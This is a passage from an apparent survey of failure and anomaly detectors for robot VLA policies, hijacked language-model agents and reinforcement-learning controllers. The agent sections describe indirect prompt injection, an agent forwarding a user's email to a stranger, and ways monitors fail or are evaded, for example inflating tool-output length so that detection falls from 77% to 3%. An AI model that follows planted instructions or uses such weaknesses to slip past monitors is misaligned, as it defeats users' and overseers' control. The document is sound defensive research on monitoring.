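STAC gave the earliest alarms for π0, but its accuracy was close to chance, so many of those alarms were false or correct only by luck. FIPER was the most accurate monitor for OpenVLA and also the slowest. ReAP had an advantage only for OpenVLA, mainly in timing. For π0, ReAP and SAFE performed about equally, and RND did nearly as well without any failures in its training data.

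These times don't show whether the alarm came soon enough to help. If a robot drops a glass 20% of the way through a run, an alarm at 33% counts as early in the table but comes too late to prevent the drop.

### Clutter and new wording

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE under conditions that differed from its calibration runs. They tried to make it more reliable by adding runs under altered conditions, which they call contrast sets. In simulation, they placed extra objects in the scene or had ChatGPT reword the instruction without changing the task. On a real Franka arm, they also changed backgrounds and objects, and combined visual changes with new wording. They reran the VLA in each altered condition because a change in its input can change everything it does afterwards.

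The simulated tests used 2,406 runs from LIBERO-Plus, in which π0 failed 36% of the time and OpenVLA 71%. The real tests included new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. π0-FAST is a variant of π0.

| Detector | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
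| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, contrast sets in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, contrast sets in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Calibration on familiar runs failed most clearly for π0 on the real arm. With α at 0.1, SAFE's F1 was 0.17. Since about 58% of the test runs failed, that score means SAFE caught roughly 9% to 16% of the failures, whatever its false-alarm rate. SAFECAST's F1 of 0.30 means it caught between 18% and 31%. Adding contrast sets only to the training runs gave an F1 of 0.45, or between 29% and 51% of failures caught.

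The small number of runs may have contributed. SAFE had only 14 successful runs of π0 for calibration, too few for the conformal rule to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 15.

SAFECAST's gain for this robot is weak evidence that its probe recognises failure better. When most runs fail, a detector can increase its F1 by raising more alarms. One that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, and SAFECAST scored lower than that at every α. The result for π0-FAST is more convincing because SAFECAST reached 0.84 at its best setting, compared with 0.79 for SAFE and 0.77 for a detector that always predicted failure.

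Rajaprakash and colleagues also compared visual, language and combined contrast sets in simulation. They varied the contrast set only in the training and calibration runs, and tested every detector on the same mixture of shifts. Their results therefore show which additions help overall, but not how badly SAFE fails under a visual shift compared with a change of wording. The combined set gave the highest F1 for both VLAs. For OpenVLA, the best F1 was 0.959 with the combined set and 0.922 with visual changes alone.

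Results on a second measure partly contradict this. The paper calls the measure ROC-AUC, but it covers only the range of false-alarm rates that the chosen thresholds reached, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 instead of 0.5.

| Contrast sets | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.484 | 0.469 |
| Language | 0.484 | 0.441 |
| Both | 0.561 | 0.282 |

Here, a value below 0.5 doesn't mean a detector is worse than guessing, and a higher value can come partly from thresholds that allow more false alarms. But the low score for π0 makes it hard to conclude that combined changes always help most.

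Rajaprakash and colleagues also added dim and coloured lighting, new table surfaces, passive sentences and instructions with negations to the training data. Detectors trained on these larger collections generally did worse than the one trained on extra objects and simple rewording.

They also reversed the goal by telling the robot to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate. π0's success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%, apparently because it often carried out the familiar task anyway. Training a failure detector on these runs didn't improve detection overall, but the test runs came from LIBERO-Plus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would flag a robot that disobeys a reversed instruction.

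### Stalled progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a monitor for stuck robots that needs neither recorded failures nor a separate vision-language model. They trained a linear probe to read from π0.5's features how much of a task remains. The training label is 1 at the start of a successful run and falls evenly to 0 at the end. The detector compares the probe's reading with the share that should remain at that time:

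score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t / T)

Here t is the current step and T is the usual length of the task. If a task usually takes 100 steps, half of it should remain at step 50. If the probe reads 0.8, the score is 0.3, which suggests that the robot has fallen behind.

They tested the detector on six simulated VLABench tasks. A quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a run, they added noise to the camera images, shifted their colours, blurred them or covered parts of them. They trained SAFE on two of these four image faults and tested it on the other two. They trained the progress detector without any image faults. In a separate test, they trained the detectors on three tasks and tested them on the other three. The table gives the AUROC for single replanning steps and for whole runs, where a run's score is its highest step score.

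| Detector | New faults: per step | New faults: per run | New tasks: per step | New tasks: per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.871 | 0.960 | 0.833 | 0.851 |
| SAFE, single step | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| SAFE, with memory (LSTM) | 0.641 | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.838 |

The progress detector did best on new faults, while SAFE's single-step version did best on new tasks. Per step, the progress detector scored 0.994 for blur and 0.938 for noise, but only 0.750 for colour shifts and 0.802 for covered images, where SAFE scored higher. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that colour shifts and covered images leave enough of the scene visible for the robot to keep making apparent progress for a while.

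Part of the result for whole runs may reflect elapsed time alone. At step 150 of a task that usually takes 100, the expected share remaining is −0.5, so the score is at least 0.5 even if the probe reads 0 (task finished). A failing robot often continues until its time runs out, so a simple timer might also separate many failed runs from normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare their detector with a timer or report warning times. Warning times matter because a timer would raise its alarm only after the robot should have finished.

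The detector can't be expected to catch a robot that reaches for the wrong fruit. When the researchers changed the fruit in the instruction, the probe's reading hardly changed, so its measure of progress probably depended on the images alone. A robot that moves steadily towards the pear would seem to be making normal progress even if the instruction said "peach".

Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a different probe on a later layer, using pairs of original and altered instructions. This probe did respond to the change, but it was much worse at measuring progress, explaining 33% of the variation compared with 95% for the original probe. They used the original in their detector.

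### Choosing failures instead of shifts

Predicting failure seems to spare the designer from choosing which kind of shift to monitor. SAFE's labels record only whether the robot succeeded, so the designer doesn't have to say whether poor lighting, a slippery object or a misread instruction caused a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests provide some evidence that this works. SAFE's single-step version scored 0.844 per step on image faults absent from its training and 0.839 on those it had seen, so it had evidently learned something common to failures from different faults.

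All four faults degraded the camera image, though, and may have confused the robot in similar ways. A probe has much less to recognise when a robot confidently carries out the wrong task. If the training data includes no such runs, the probe will not have been trained to treat confident, steady movement as a sign of failure.

The designer therefore chooses which shifts to monitor by choosing which failures to include in the training data. SAFECAST makes this choice explicit, because its contrast sets are in effect a list of expected shifts. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may still get worse under shifts outside that list. Designers also choose what to monitor when they use methods that need no recorded failures. VLA-FAIL checks for unfamiliar features and erratic plans, and the progress detector checks for delay, so both can miss a mistake that the robot makes smoothly and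 on time in familiar surroundings.

To catch a robot that ignores new instructions, a designer could change the instruction in a familiar scene, label each run by whether the robot followed the new instruction, and train a probe on those labels. The probe would also need features that reflect the instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that π0.5's language network was barely sensitive to a changed noun in its first few layers, became sensitive around the sixth, and was less sensitive in the last. This suggests that the model encodes the new word even when its actions don't follow it, and that a probe on the middle layers might detect the conflict. The researchers did not test such a probe as a failure detector.

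## Language-model agents: unseen tools and changed tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a user's request by calling tools, such as an email client, a web browser or a payment service. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and decides on the next call. The record of a whole run is called a trace. Like a robot arm, the agent can receive new instructions, but it can also gain new tools, while the arm always acts through the same joints and gripper.

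Novelty alone is a poor reason to stop a language-model agent. Suppose an agent books trains one day, and the next day a user asks it to compare insurance policies with a newly installed tool. The request, the documents and the tool are all new, but nothing is wrong. Now suppose a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent forwards the email to a stranger. The call looks familiar because the agent has sent hundreds of emails before, but it doesn't fit the request.

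One cause of such behaviour is indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. An agent that follows them has been hijacked, but its task has not shifted, because the user still wants the same thing. The task shifts if the user changes the request halfway through, and a monitor then has to compare later actions with the new request.

### Where novelty still works

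Some agents do the same job every day. If a refund agent always follows the same five steps, an unexpected sixth is a good reason to raise an alarm. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents a firewall, built from records of normal tool calls, for agents with such structured workflows.

In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply novelty detection to more varied work. Their detector turns each run into a graph of its steps, with links for order, delegation and the flow of data. A network converts the graph into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from that list to the nearest of 150 clusters of normal runs. With a single cluster, the detector caught 66% of abnormal runs instead of 95%, because normal runs differ so much.

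In the main test, Skynet caught 89% of 808 abnormal runs and raised false alarms on 0.89% of 562 normal ones. But the normal test runs came from the same collection as the training data, while the abnormal runs came from three other benchmarks, so a detector that only recognised whether a run came from that collection could have done just as well. Skynet caught only 74% of the indirect prompt injections, and the researchers attribute this to how closely those runs resemble normal work.

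### Trajectory Guard: does the plan fit the task?

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small detector on 5,752 normal runs to judge both whether a plan suits its task and whether its steps make sense together. It works as follows:

1. A language encoder turns the task and each step of the plan into lists of numbers.
2. One network compresses the task into 128 numbers.
3. A recurrent network reads the steps in order and compresses the plan into another 128 numbers.
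4. A decoder tries to rebuild the steps from the compressed plan.

Training minimises a sum of two losses:

loss = fit loss + 0.5 · reconstruction loss

fit loss = max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1)

Here d is the distance between two compressed lists, and the "other plan" comes from a different task in the same training batch. If a task is 0.4 from its own plan and 0.9 from the other one, the fit loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the other plan is at least 1.4 away. Because a normal plan for one task is a wrong plan for another, the detector can learn to recognize mismatches without training on bad runs.

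The reconstruction loss is the squared error of the rebuilt steps. A malformed plan should raise this loss, as an unfamiliar image does in an image autoencoder.

Advani created abnormal runs by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal ones. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone services also searches for new apps to download. The main test used 1,000 normal runs and 836 altered ones from two collections, Galileo and AgentAlign.

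| Test data | Normal runs | Abnormal runs | F1 | Recall (share of abnormal runs caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | 250 | 248 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| AgentAlign | 750 | 588 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| RAS-Eval (security tests) | 0 | 3,802 | not reported | 0.86 |
| Who&When (failures of agent teams) | 0 | 184 | not reported | 0.92 |

The last two rows contain no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. A detector that flagged every run would have a recall of 1 on both. RAS-Eval and Who&When also come from different sources than the training data, so an unfamiliar format may have caused some of the alarms.

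On validation data, F1 was 0.92 with both losses, 0.82 with the fit loss alone and 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone. Advani also averaged the steps of each run into one list of numbers and applied standard outlier detectors. The best, a variational autoencoder, reached an F1 of 0.69, and an isolation forest reached 0.53. Flagging every run would have scored about 0.63. Averaging hides a single wrong step among many good ones and discards the order of the steps.

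Trajectory Guard has a milder version of the same problem, because it compresses every plan into 128 numbers regardless of length. Its F1 fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of 11 or more.

### TrajAD: finding the faulty step

An alarm is more useful if it shows where the run went wrong, because the agent can then return to the previous step and try again. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a run went wrong and identify its first faulty step.

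They took successful runs, introduced an error at a chosen step and had another model continue from there. The three kinds of error were a mistake that makes the task fail, a needless detour or loop, and carrying on when the task is impossible or already finished. This produced 63,484 runs, half of them normal, with the location of every error known in advance.

On test runs, TrajAD's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal runs) was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without the special training. The difference was much larger for locating errors. TrajAD gave the right step and a roughly matching description of the error in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the model without the training. Answers had to include the description because models could often guess the step number without identifying the error.

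The researchers also trained a version of TrajAD without any tasks from simulated physical environments and tested it on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.84 with full training, but its location score fell from 53% to 38%. The test covered unfamiliar tasks with familiar kinds of error, so it doesn't show how TrajAD would handle a fourth kind of error.

### Activations before and after reading

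A planted instruction may also leave a trace inside the model before the agent acts. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for this trace in the model's learned features, or activations. They recorded the activations at the last word fragment of the input, once with only the user's request and once after the model had also read an outside text:

Δ = activations(request + text) − activations(request)

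A logistic regression then classified Δ as clean or drifted. Subtracting the activations for the request lets one classifier work across many requests. The researchers trained it on texts with and without planted instructions, then tested it on kinds of instruction absent from training, including malicious ones. The best layers gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 for each of six models from that period. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 cases, the AUROC for one model was 0.934, and retraining the classifier on similar data raised it to 0.989.

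A large Δ doesn't mean that the agent has been hijacked. In a related version of the method, the distance between the two sets of activations was about the same whether or not the model followed the planted instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues were also unsure what the activations capture. The drift was already detectable in early layers, so the signal may reflect the structure of the text more than its meaning.

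Later work showed that a probe of this general type can easily learn the wrong thing. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that read an agent's activations at a single moment, without subtracting an earlier reading. Researchers usually test such probes by comparing moments just after an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. On this test, a simple classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

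Kale and Vishwanath compared each injection attack with the same moment in a run without the injection, and with harmless text in the attack's format. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median 80% of the moments without an injection and 98% of the harmless texts. Adding such cases to the training data as normal examples cut these rates to 17% and 11%. In applications absent from training, the probes trained this way still had low false-alarm rates, but they caught only 58% of injections without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

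Activation probes need the model's internal activations, which users of closed models can't access. *DriftNet* (2026) reads only the trace, so it doesn't need them. Another option is to feed the trace to a small open model and probe that model instead. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that when one such model was given other models' traces, a probe on it did about as well as probes on those models themselves.

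### Six ways to read a trace

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, October 2026) is the most thorough comparison of trace detectors. It compares five detectors trained on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains, including banking and coding. Each detector scored the record of a finished run.

The behavioural detector used ten numbers that don't identify any tool, such as the number of calls and the length of tool outputs. The combined detector used these numbers and a count of calls to each known tool. The sequence detector used the same ten numbers and the order in which tools were called. The step detector followed DriftNet's design and turned each call, with its settings and output, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The text detector used word frequencies.

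The sixth detector, AlignmentCheck, was not trained on either collection of runs in the study. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, but no tool outputs, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The table gives its results with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Share of alarms that are real if 2% of runs are hijacked | AUROC by domain, with that domain held out of training | AUROC on AgentDojo |
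|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 5.4% | 0.79–0.90 | 0.482 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 7.6% | 0.74–0.86 | 0.473 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 23.8% | 0.64–0.74 | 0.513 |
| Step | 0.998 | not reported | 0.90–0.96 | 0.481 |
| Text | 0.999 | at least 77% | 0.98–1.00 | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 7.3% | 0.83–0.93 (no training) | 0.930 |

### When attacks are rare

An AUROC of 0.879 sounds good, yet only 7.6% of the combined detector's alarms would be real if 2% of runs were hijacked. The reason is the base rate, the share of all runs that are bad. If π is the base rate, then

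share of alarms that are real = π · detection rate / [π · detection rate + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate]

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95% of bad runs and raises false alarms on 1% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad and 95 of those trigger an alarm. The other 99,900 runs produce 999 false alarms. So 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, come from bad runs.

Catching every bad run would leave the share of alarms that are real at about 9% (100 of 1,099). Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall on its balanced tests imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so at this base rate only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

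A detector whose alarms are mostly false may still be acceptable if checking them takes little effort. In the example, the detector reduces 100,000 runs to 1,094 that need a closer look. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. In practice, a strange but legitimate request could easily trigger a false alarm in both.

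The kind of normal runs used in a test matters as much as the base rate. AgentDrift includes harmless runs that are meant to be hard to tell from attacks, and the combined detector flagged 39% of these, compared with 12% of ordinary runs. With 2% of runs hijacked, 11.7% of alarms would be real if all the normal runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard to tell from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven earlier evaluations, including those of Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and Skynet. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

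### How a new tool becomes a zero

The domains in AgentDrift have no tools in common, so every tool in a domain held out from training is new to the detector. The sequence detector had ranked runs better than the behavioural one on familiar tools, but on new tools it did worse in all five domains, as did the combined detector.

Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names in the ordinary test runs to separate the effect of new tools from that of a new domain. When about half of the calls went to hidden tools, the combined detector no longer outperformed the behavioural one. When all of the calls did, the combined detector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.830 for the behavioural detector and 0.674 for the sequence detector. The combined detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the sequence detector's from 4.5% to 74%.

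The combined detector fails because it keeps a separate count for each tool in its training data and ignores all others. A run that uses only new tools therefore becomes a list of zeros, whether the agent was reading a calendar or sending money.

The detector can treat a count of zero for a familiar tool as evidence of an attack. It is a logistic regression that first rescales each count by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose normal runs often use a search tool, with a mean of two calls and a standard deviation of one, and the detector gives the tool a weight of −0.8 because searching suggests a normal run. A run without a call to that tool then gets a rescaled count of −2, which adds −0.8 × −2 = 1.6 to its score, although the agent may have searched with a new tool.

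Across the five held-out domains, the zero tool counts added between 1.65 and 1.90 to every score, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven. Within a domain, the addition is the same for every run, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it pushes many normal runs over the threshold. In effect, the detector flagged new tools, though it wasn't trained to. The ranking got worse because it now depended entirely on behavioural weights fitted to work alongside the tool counts, and these did worse than the weights of the purely behavioural detector.

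The sequence detector had a similar fault. It represents every unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" symbol, which never occurred in training.

A simple remedy is to make tools unknown during training. For the combined detector, Abbasi and colleagues added a copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero. This made it nearly equivalent to the behavioural detector on new tools. For the sequence detector, they replaced a random 20% of tools with the unknown symbol. With every tool name hidden, its AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794 and its false-alarm rate stayed at 7% or below. Its performance on familiar tools did not get worse.

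The step detector had no such gap because it can place a new tool's name near names with similar meanings. It still ranked runs well in new domains, but its threshold was no longer suitable there. In three domains, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In the other two, it caught only 35% and 62% of attacks, compared with 80% in the ordinary test.

AgentDrift is an extreme case, since real domains usually share some tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging applications. When they held out one application at a time, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behavioural one.

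### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues then tested all six detectors on 2,294 hijacked and 392 normal runs from AgentDojo. About 70% of these runs contained no tool from AgentDrift. Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 1.00 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks are detectable.

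The text detector's results suggest that the problem was wording that differed between normal and attacked runs. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of normal training runs but only 5% of attacked ones, evidently because the program that generated the data used different templates for each. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every attacked run and in no normal one. A detector can learn either pattern without learning anything about hijacked behaviour.

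The behavioural detector relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can influence. When Abbasi and colleagues altered that length in the attacked AgentDrift runs, the share of attacks caught by the combined detector, which also uses output length, fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether agents would still follow the altered attacks.

AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930, probably in part because it compares actions with the request and doesn't depend on a fixed list of tools. It does depend on the meaning of tool names, and hiding the names lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765. The AgentDojo result may also somewhat overstate its performance, since Meta developed AlignmentCheck and had evaluated it on that benchmark.

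Even so, it raised too many false alarms. With Llama, it flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17% of normal ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, fewer than 10% of its alarms would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and only 4% of normal ones, which would raise the share of real alarms to 32%. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31% of normal runs, and the share would fall to 5%.

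Checking individual calls against the request has the same difficulty. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes an auditor that infers which calls a task should need and passes suspicious calls to a language model for review. About a third of harmless tasks still triggered an alarm after the review. A user's request seldom lists every web page or message the agent will need to read, so a legitimate lookup can seem to fall outside the task.

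### When labels replace novelty

Most of these detectors learned from labelled bad runs, and that changes what their scores measure. Suppose a run is summarised by one number, which in normal runs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A novelty detector scores its distance from 0. Now suppose the designer also collects hijacked runs, whose number has a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. The best way to separate the two groups is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

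score = ln [p(x | hijacked) / p(x | normal)] = 3x − 4.5

A run at −10 is ten standard deviations from normal runs, so the novelty detector flags it. The labelled detector scores it −34.5 and classifies it as normal with near certainty, because the run lies in the opposite direction from the known attacks.

A detector is not a novelty detector if labelled bad runs determine which differences raise its score. By this standard, TrajAD, the activation probes and the five detectors trained on AgentDrift are not novelty detectors, even when they work on new tasks. Testing them on new kinds of failure would require leaving every example of those kinds out of training.

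Trajectory Guard is a mixed case. Its networks were trained only on normal runs, but Advani chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 on validation runs with errors inserted by GPT-5. The errors affected how high a score had to be to raise an alarm, but not which runs scored highest. Skynet set its threshold from normal runs alone, but its training also used copies of those runs altered to break chosen rules, such as which agent should do what. Although it needed no recorded attacks, its designers' expectations about what might go wrong still influenced what it learned to treat as unusual.

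## Testing detectors: OOD-RL-Bench

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare because each group chooses its own faults. In CartPole, for example, Prashant and colleagues reported very different scores for PEDM than Haider and colleagues did. OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew published in July 2026, tests eight detectors on the same nine faults in LunarLander, one fault at a time.

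The researchers trained one policy, which averaged about 230 points per flight, and fitted each detector to 30 normal flights. They then tested the detectors on 20 flights per fault. These flights lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began at step 166, leaving at most 334 steps to detect it.

Three of the detectors, Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder and kernel density estimation, score one state at a time. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability around every normal state, adds up the bumps, and gives a high anomaly score where the total is low. Window statistics, CUSUM and Lyapunov divergence look for patterns over several steps. PEDM and ensemble disagreement both predict the next state from the current state and action, but ensemble disagreement measures how much several networks' predictions differ, not how wrong they are.

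### Recorded and live faults

Five of the nine faults affect only sensor readings, and Mittag and colleagues added these faults to recordings of normal flights. The other four affect the engines or the physics, so the researchers ran the simulator again with each fault in place.

Suppose an experimenter edited a recording so that the craft fell twice as fast from step 166 onward. The recorded engine commands would still be those for a craft falling at normal speed, although a working policy would have fired the main engine more. The edited recording would therefore combine states and actions that no real flight produces, and a detector that uses both might respond to this mismatch instead of the change in physics.

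Adding sensor faults to a recording is also a simplification, because the policy flew with correct readings and only the detector's copy contains errors. This matches a fault in the link to a monitoring computer, but a broken tilt sensor would usually give the policy wrong readings too. In the 2021 benchmark from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, the policy received the faulty readings, which changed the rest of the flight. A live sensor fault may be easier to detect than one added to a recording, because it can drive the craft into unfamiliar states.

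The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault.

| Fault | Effect from step 166 | Injected into | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Adds random errors to all eight readings | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Shuffled readings | Moves some sensors' readings to other time steps | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Sets random readings to zero | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 |
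| Sudden shift | Moves all readings and widens their spread | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Scaled physics | Multiplies every change of state by a constant | Live flight | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | Repeats an engine command instead of following new ones | Live flight | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | Raises the same multiplier over 200 steps | Live flight | PEDM | 0.869 |
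| Delayed observations | Replaces each state with one from up to ten steps earlier | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Physics scaled under one action | Applies the multiplier only when the main engine fires | Live flight | PEDM | 0.636 |

### Why some faults are easy and others hard

Sensor noise is easy to detect because a lander moves only slightly from one step to the next. Suppose a reading has a standard deviation of 1 over a normal flight but usually changes by about 0.02 per step. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes successive readings differ by about 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.7, or 35 times the usual change. Shuffled readings also jump from step to step, even though each sensor's set of values stays the same. The window statistics include differences between successive readings, so they reveal both faults immediately.

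A score of 0.999 on such a fault is weak evidence that a detector is good. Wu and Keogh (2020) made this point about tests outside reinforcement learning in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. They solved 316 of the 367 problems in a popular Yahoo benchmark with a single line of code each, mostly by looking for unusual jumps between readings. A similar line would probably detect the noise fault in LunarLander.

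Delayed observations contain no such jumps after the first delayed step, so the only lasting clue is a mismatch between the readings and the recorded engine commands. This mismatch is often absent, because a policy may fire the same engine for many steps in a row, which makes the command from a few steps later identical.

The low score for physics scaled under one action may come from the labels more than from the detectors. The benchmark labels every step after the start of the fault as abnormal, but the physics changes only while the main engine fires. Suppose the engine fires in a share f of those steps, and a detector recognises every one of them but can only guess on the rest. Its AUROC is then

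f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.5 + f / 2

If the engine fired in 27% of steps, a detector that was perfect in this sense would score about 0.636, the same as PEDM. The researchers don't report how often the engine fired. A detector could exceed this limit by combining evidence from several steps, or by recognising the unfamiliar states the fault causes.

The stuck actuator gives kernel density an advantage for a different reason. The recording contains the command the policy gave, not the one the engines carried out, so PEDM can detect the fault only through its prediction errors. The repeated command soon drives the craft into states that are rare in normal flights, and kernel density detects those states without identifying the actuator as the cause.

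PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874, and window statistics came second with 0.839. PEDM's lead comes almost entirely from two faults, delayed observations and physics scaled under one action, where window statistics scored 0.533 and 0.489. On the other seven faults, both detectors averaged about 0.933. A benchmark with a different mix of faults could easily rank window statistics first.

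### Scores that rise without a fault

A detector's scores can rise late in a flight even if nothing has gone wrong. Mittag and colleagues measured this drift by taking normal flights and labelling every step from 166 onwards as abnormal. Without drift, a detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these false labels.

Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812. This detector finds a stretch of normal flight that resembles the current one and measures how quickly the two grow apart. If they start 0.1 apart and are 0.4 apart some steps later, the distance has quadrupled, which contributes ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the score. The drift might come from craft that have landed. They hardly move, so the initial distance can be close to zero, and even a tiny movement multiplies it many times.

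Five other detectors, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the false labels. Kernel density scored 0.376, so its anomaly scores tended to fall during a normal flight. When late abnormal steps are compared with early normal ones, this drift makes those five detectors look better than they are and kernel density look worse.

Matched-time comparison removes this effect by comparing scores from the same step, such as step 300, of a faulty flight and a normal flight that started from the same random seed. Lyapunov divergence averaged an AUROC of 0.901 over the nine faults when the researchers compared steps within each faulty flight, but only 0.539 with matched times. PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

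Subtracting the drift from the original score would be simpler, and the benchmark includes a measure that does so:

adjusted AUROC = original AUROC − AUROC on false labels + 0.5

However, this penalises good detectors. PEDM scored about 0.67 on the false labels, so its adjusted AUROC could not exceed about 0.83 even if it separated every faulty step from every normal one.

Faulty and normal craft can still be at different stages of flight when compared at the same time step. A live fault may delay the landing, so that the faulty craft is still braking at step 300 while the normal one is already on the pad. A detector that scores flying craft higher than landed ones would then seem to detect the fault. The researchers accept this as a consequence of the fault, since an operator would observe the same delay.

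Wu and Keogh described a related problem, run-to-failure bias. When most recordings end soon after something breaks, a method that always flags the end of the recording does well. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports an example from tests of instruction-following robots. Successful runs stopped as soon as the robot completed its task, after a median of 13 replanning steps, while failed runs continued to the time limit, with a median of 28. Run length alone was therefore enough to identify every failure.

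Four monitors reached AUROCs between 0.836 and 1.000 when they used the highest score from each whole run. When they were limited to the first five replanning steps, which every run completed, their AUROCs fell to between 0.444 and 0.629. The whole-run results are not evidence that the monitors work. Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so the five-step results are too uncertain to prove that the monitors are useless.

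Adding an extra mug to the scene raised the number of failures to 51. In this setting, the researchers compared only runs that were still in progress at the same step. One monitor measured how much the robot's planned actions changed when the instruction was reworded. It had an AUROC of about 0.60 from the first step. Plan consistency was no better than guessing at first, but it did better than the rewording monitor by about the twelfth step.

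### The severity sweep

The score for a fault also depends on how strong the fault is. OOD-RL-Bench gives every fault a severity σ from 0 to 1, and a severity sweep repeats the test at several values. Scaled physics multiplies each change of state by 1 + 1.5σ. The table gives PEDM's results. In the last column, the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of abnormal steps.

| Severity | Multiplier | AUROC | Normal steps above the threshold |
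|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The score of 0.927 in the table of faults is for the highest severity here. At that severity, the craft's state changes more than twice as fast as normal, but catching 95% of the affected steps would still mean false alarms on about one in six normal steps. For a 15% change, detection is only slightly better than chance.

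Severity values are not comparable across faults. A severity of 0.8 sets the physics multiplier to 2.2 but delays observations by eight steps, and there is no reason to think these disturbances are equally large. The sweep is more useful for finding the weakest version of a single fault that a detector can catch.

### First in AUROC, last to raise an alarm

PEDM took an average of 271.9 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm, longer than any other detector. A flight without an alarm counts as 334 steps, so PEDM probably raised no alarm in many flights. When the physics was scaled under one action, it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights.

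| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
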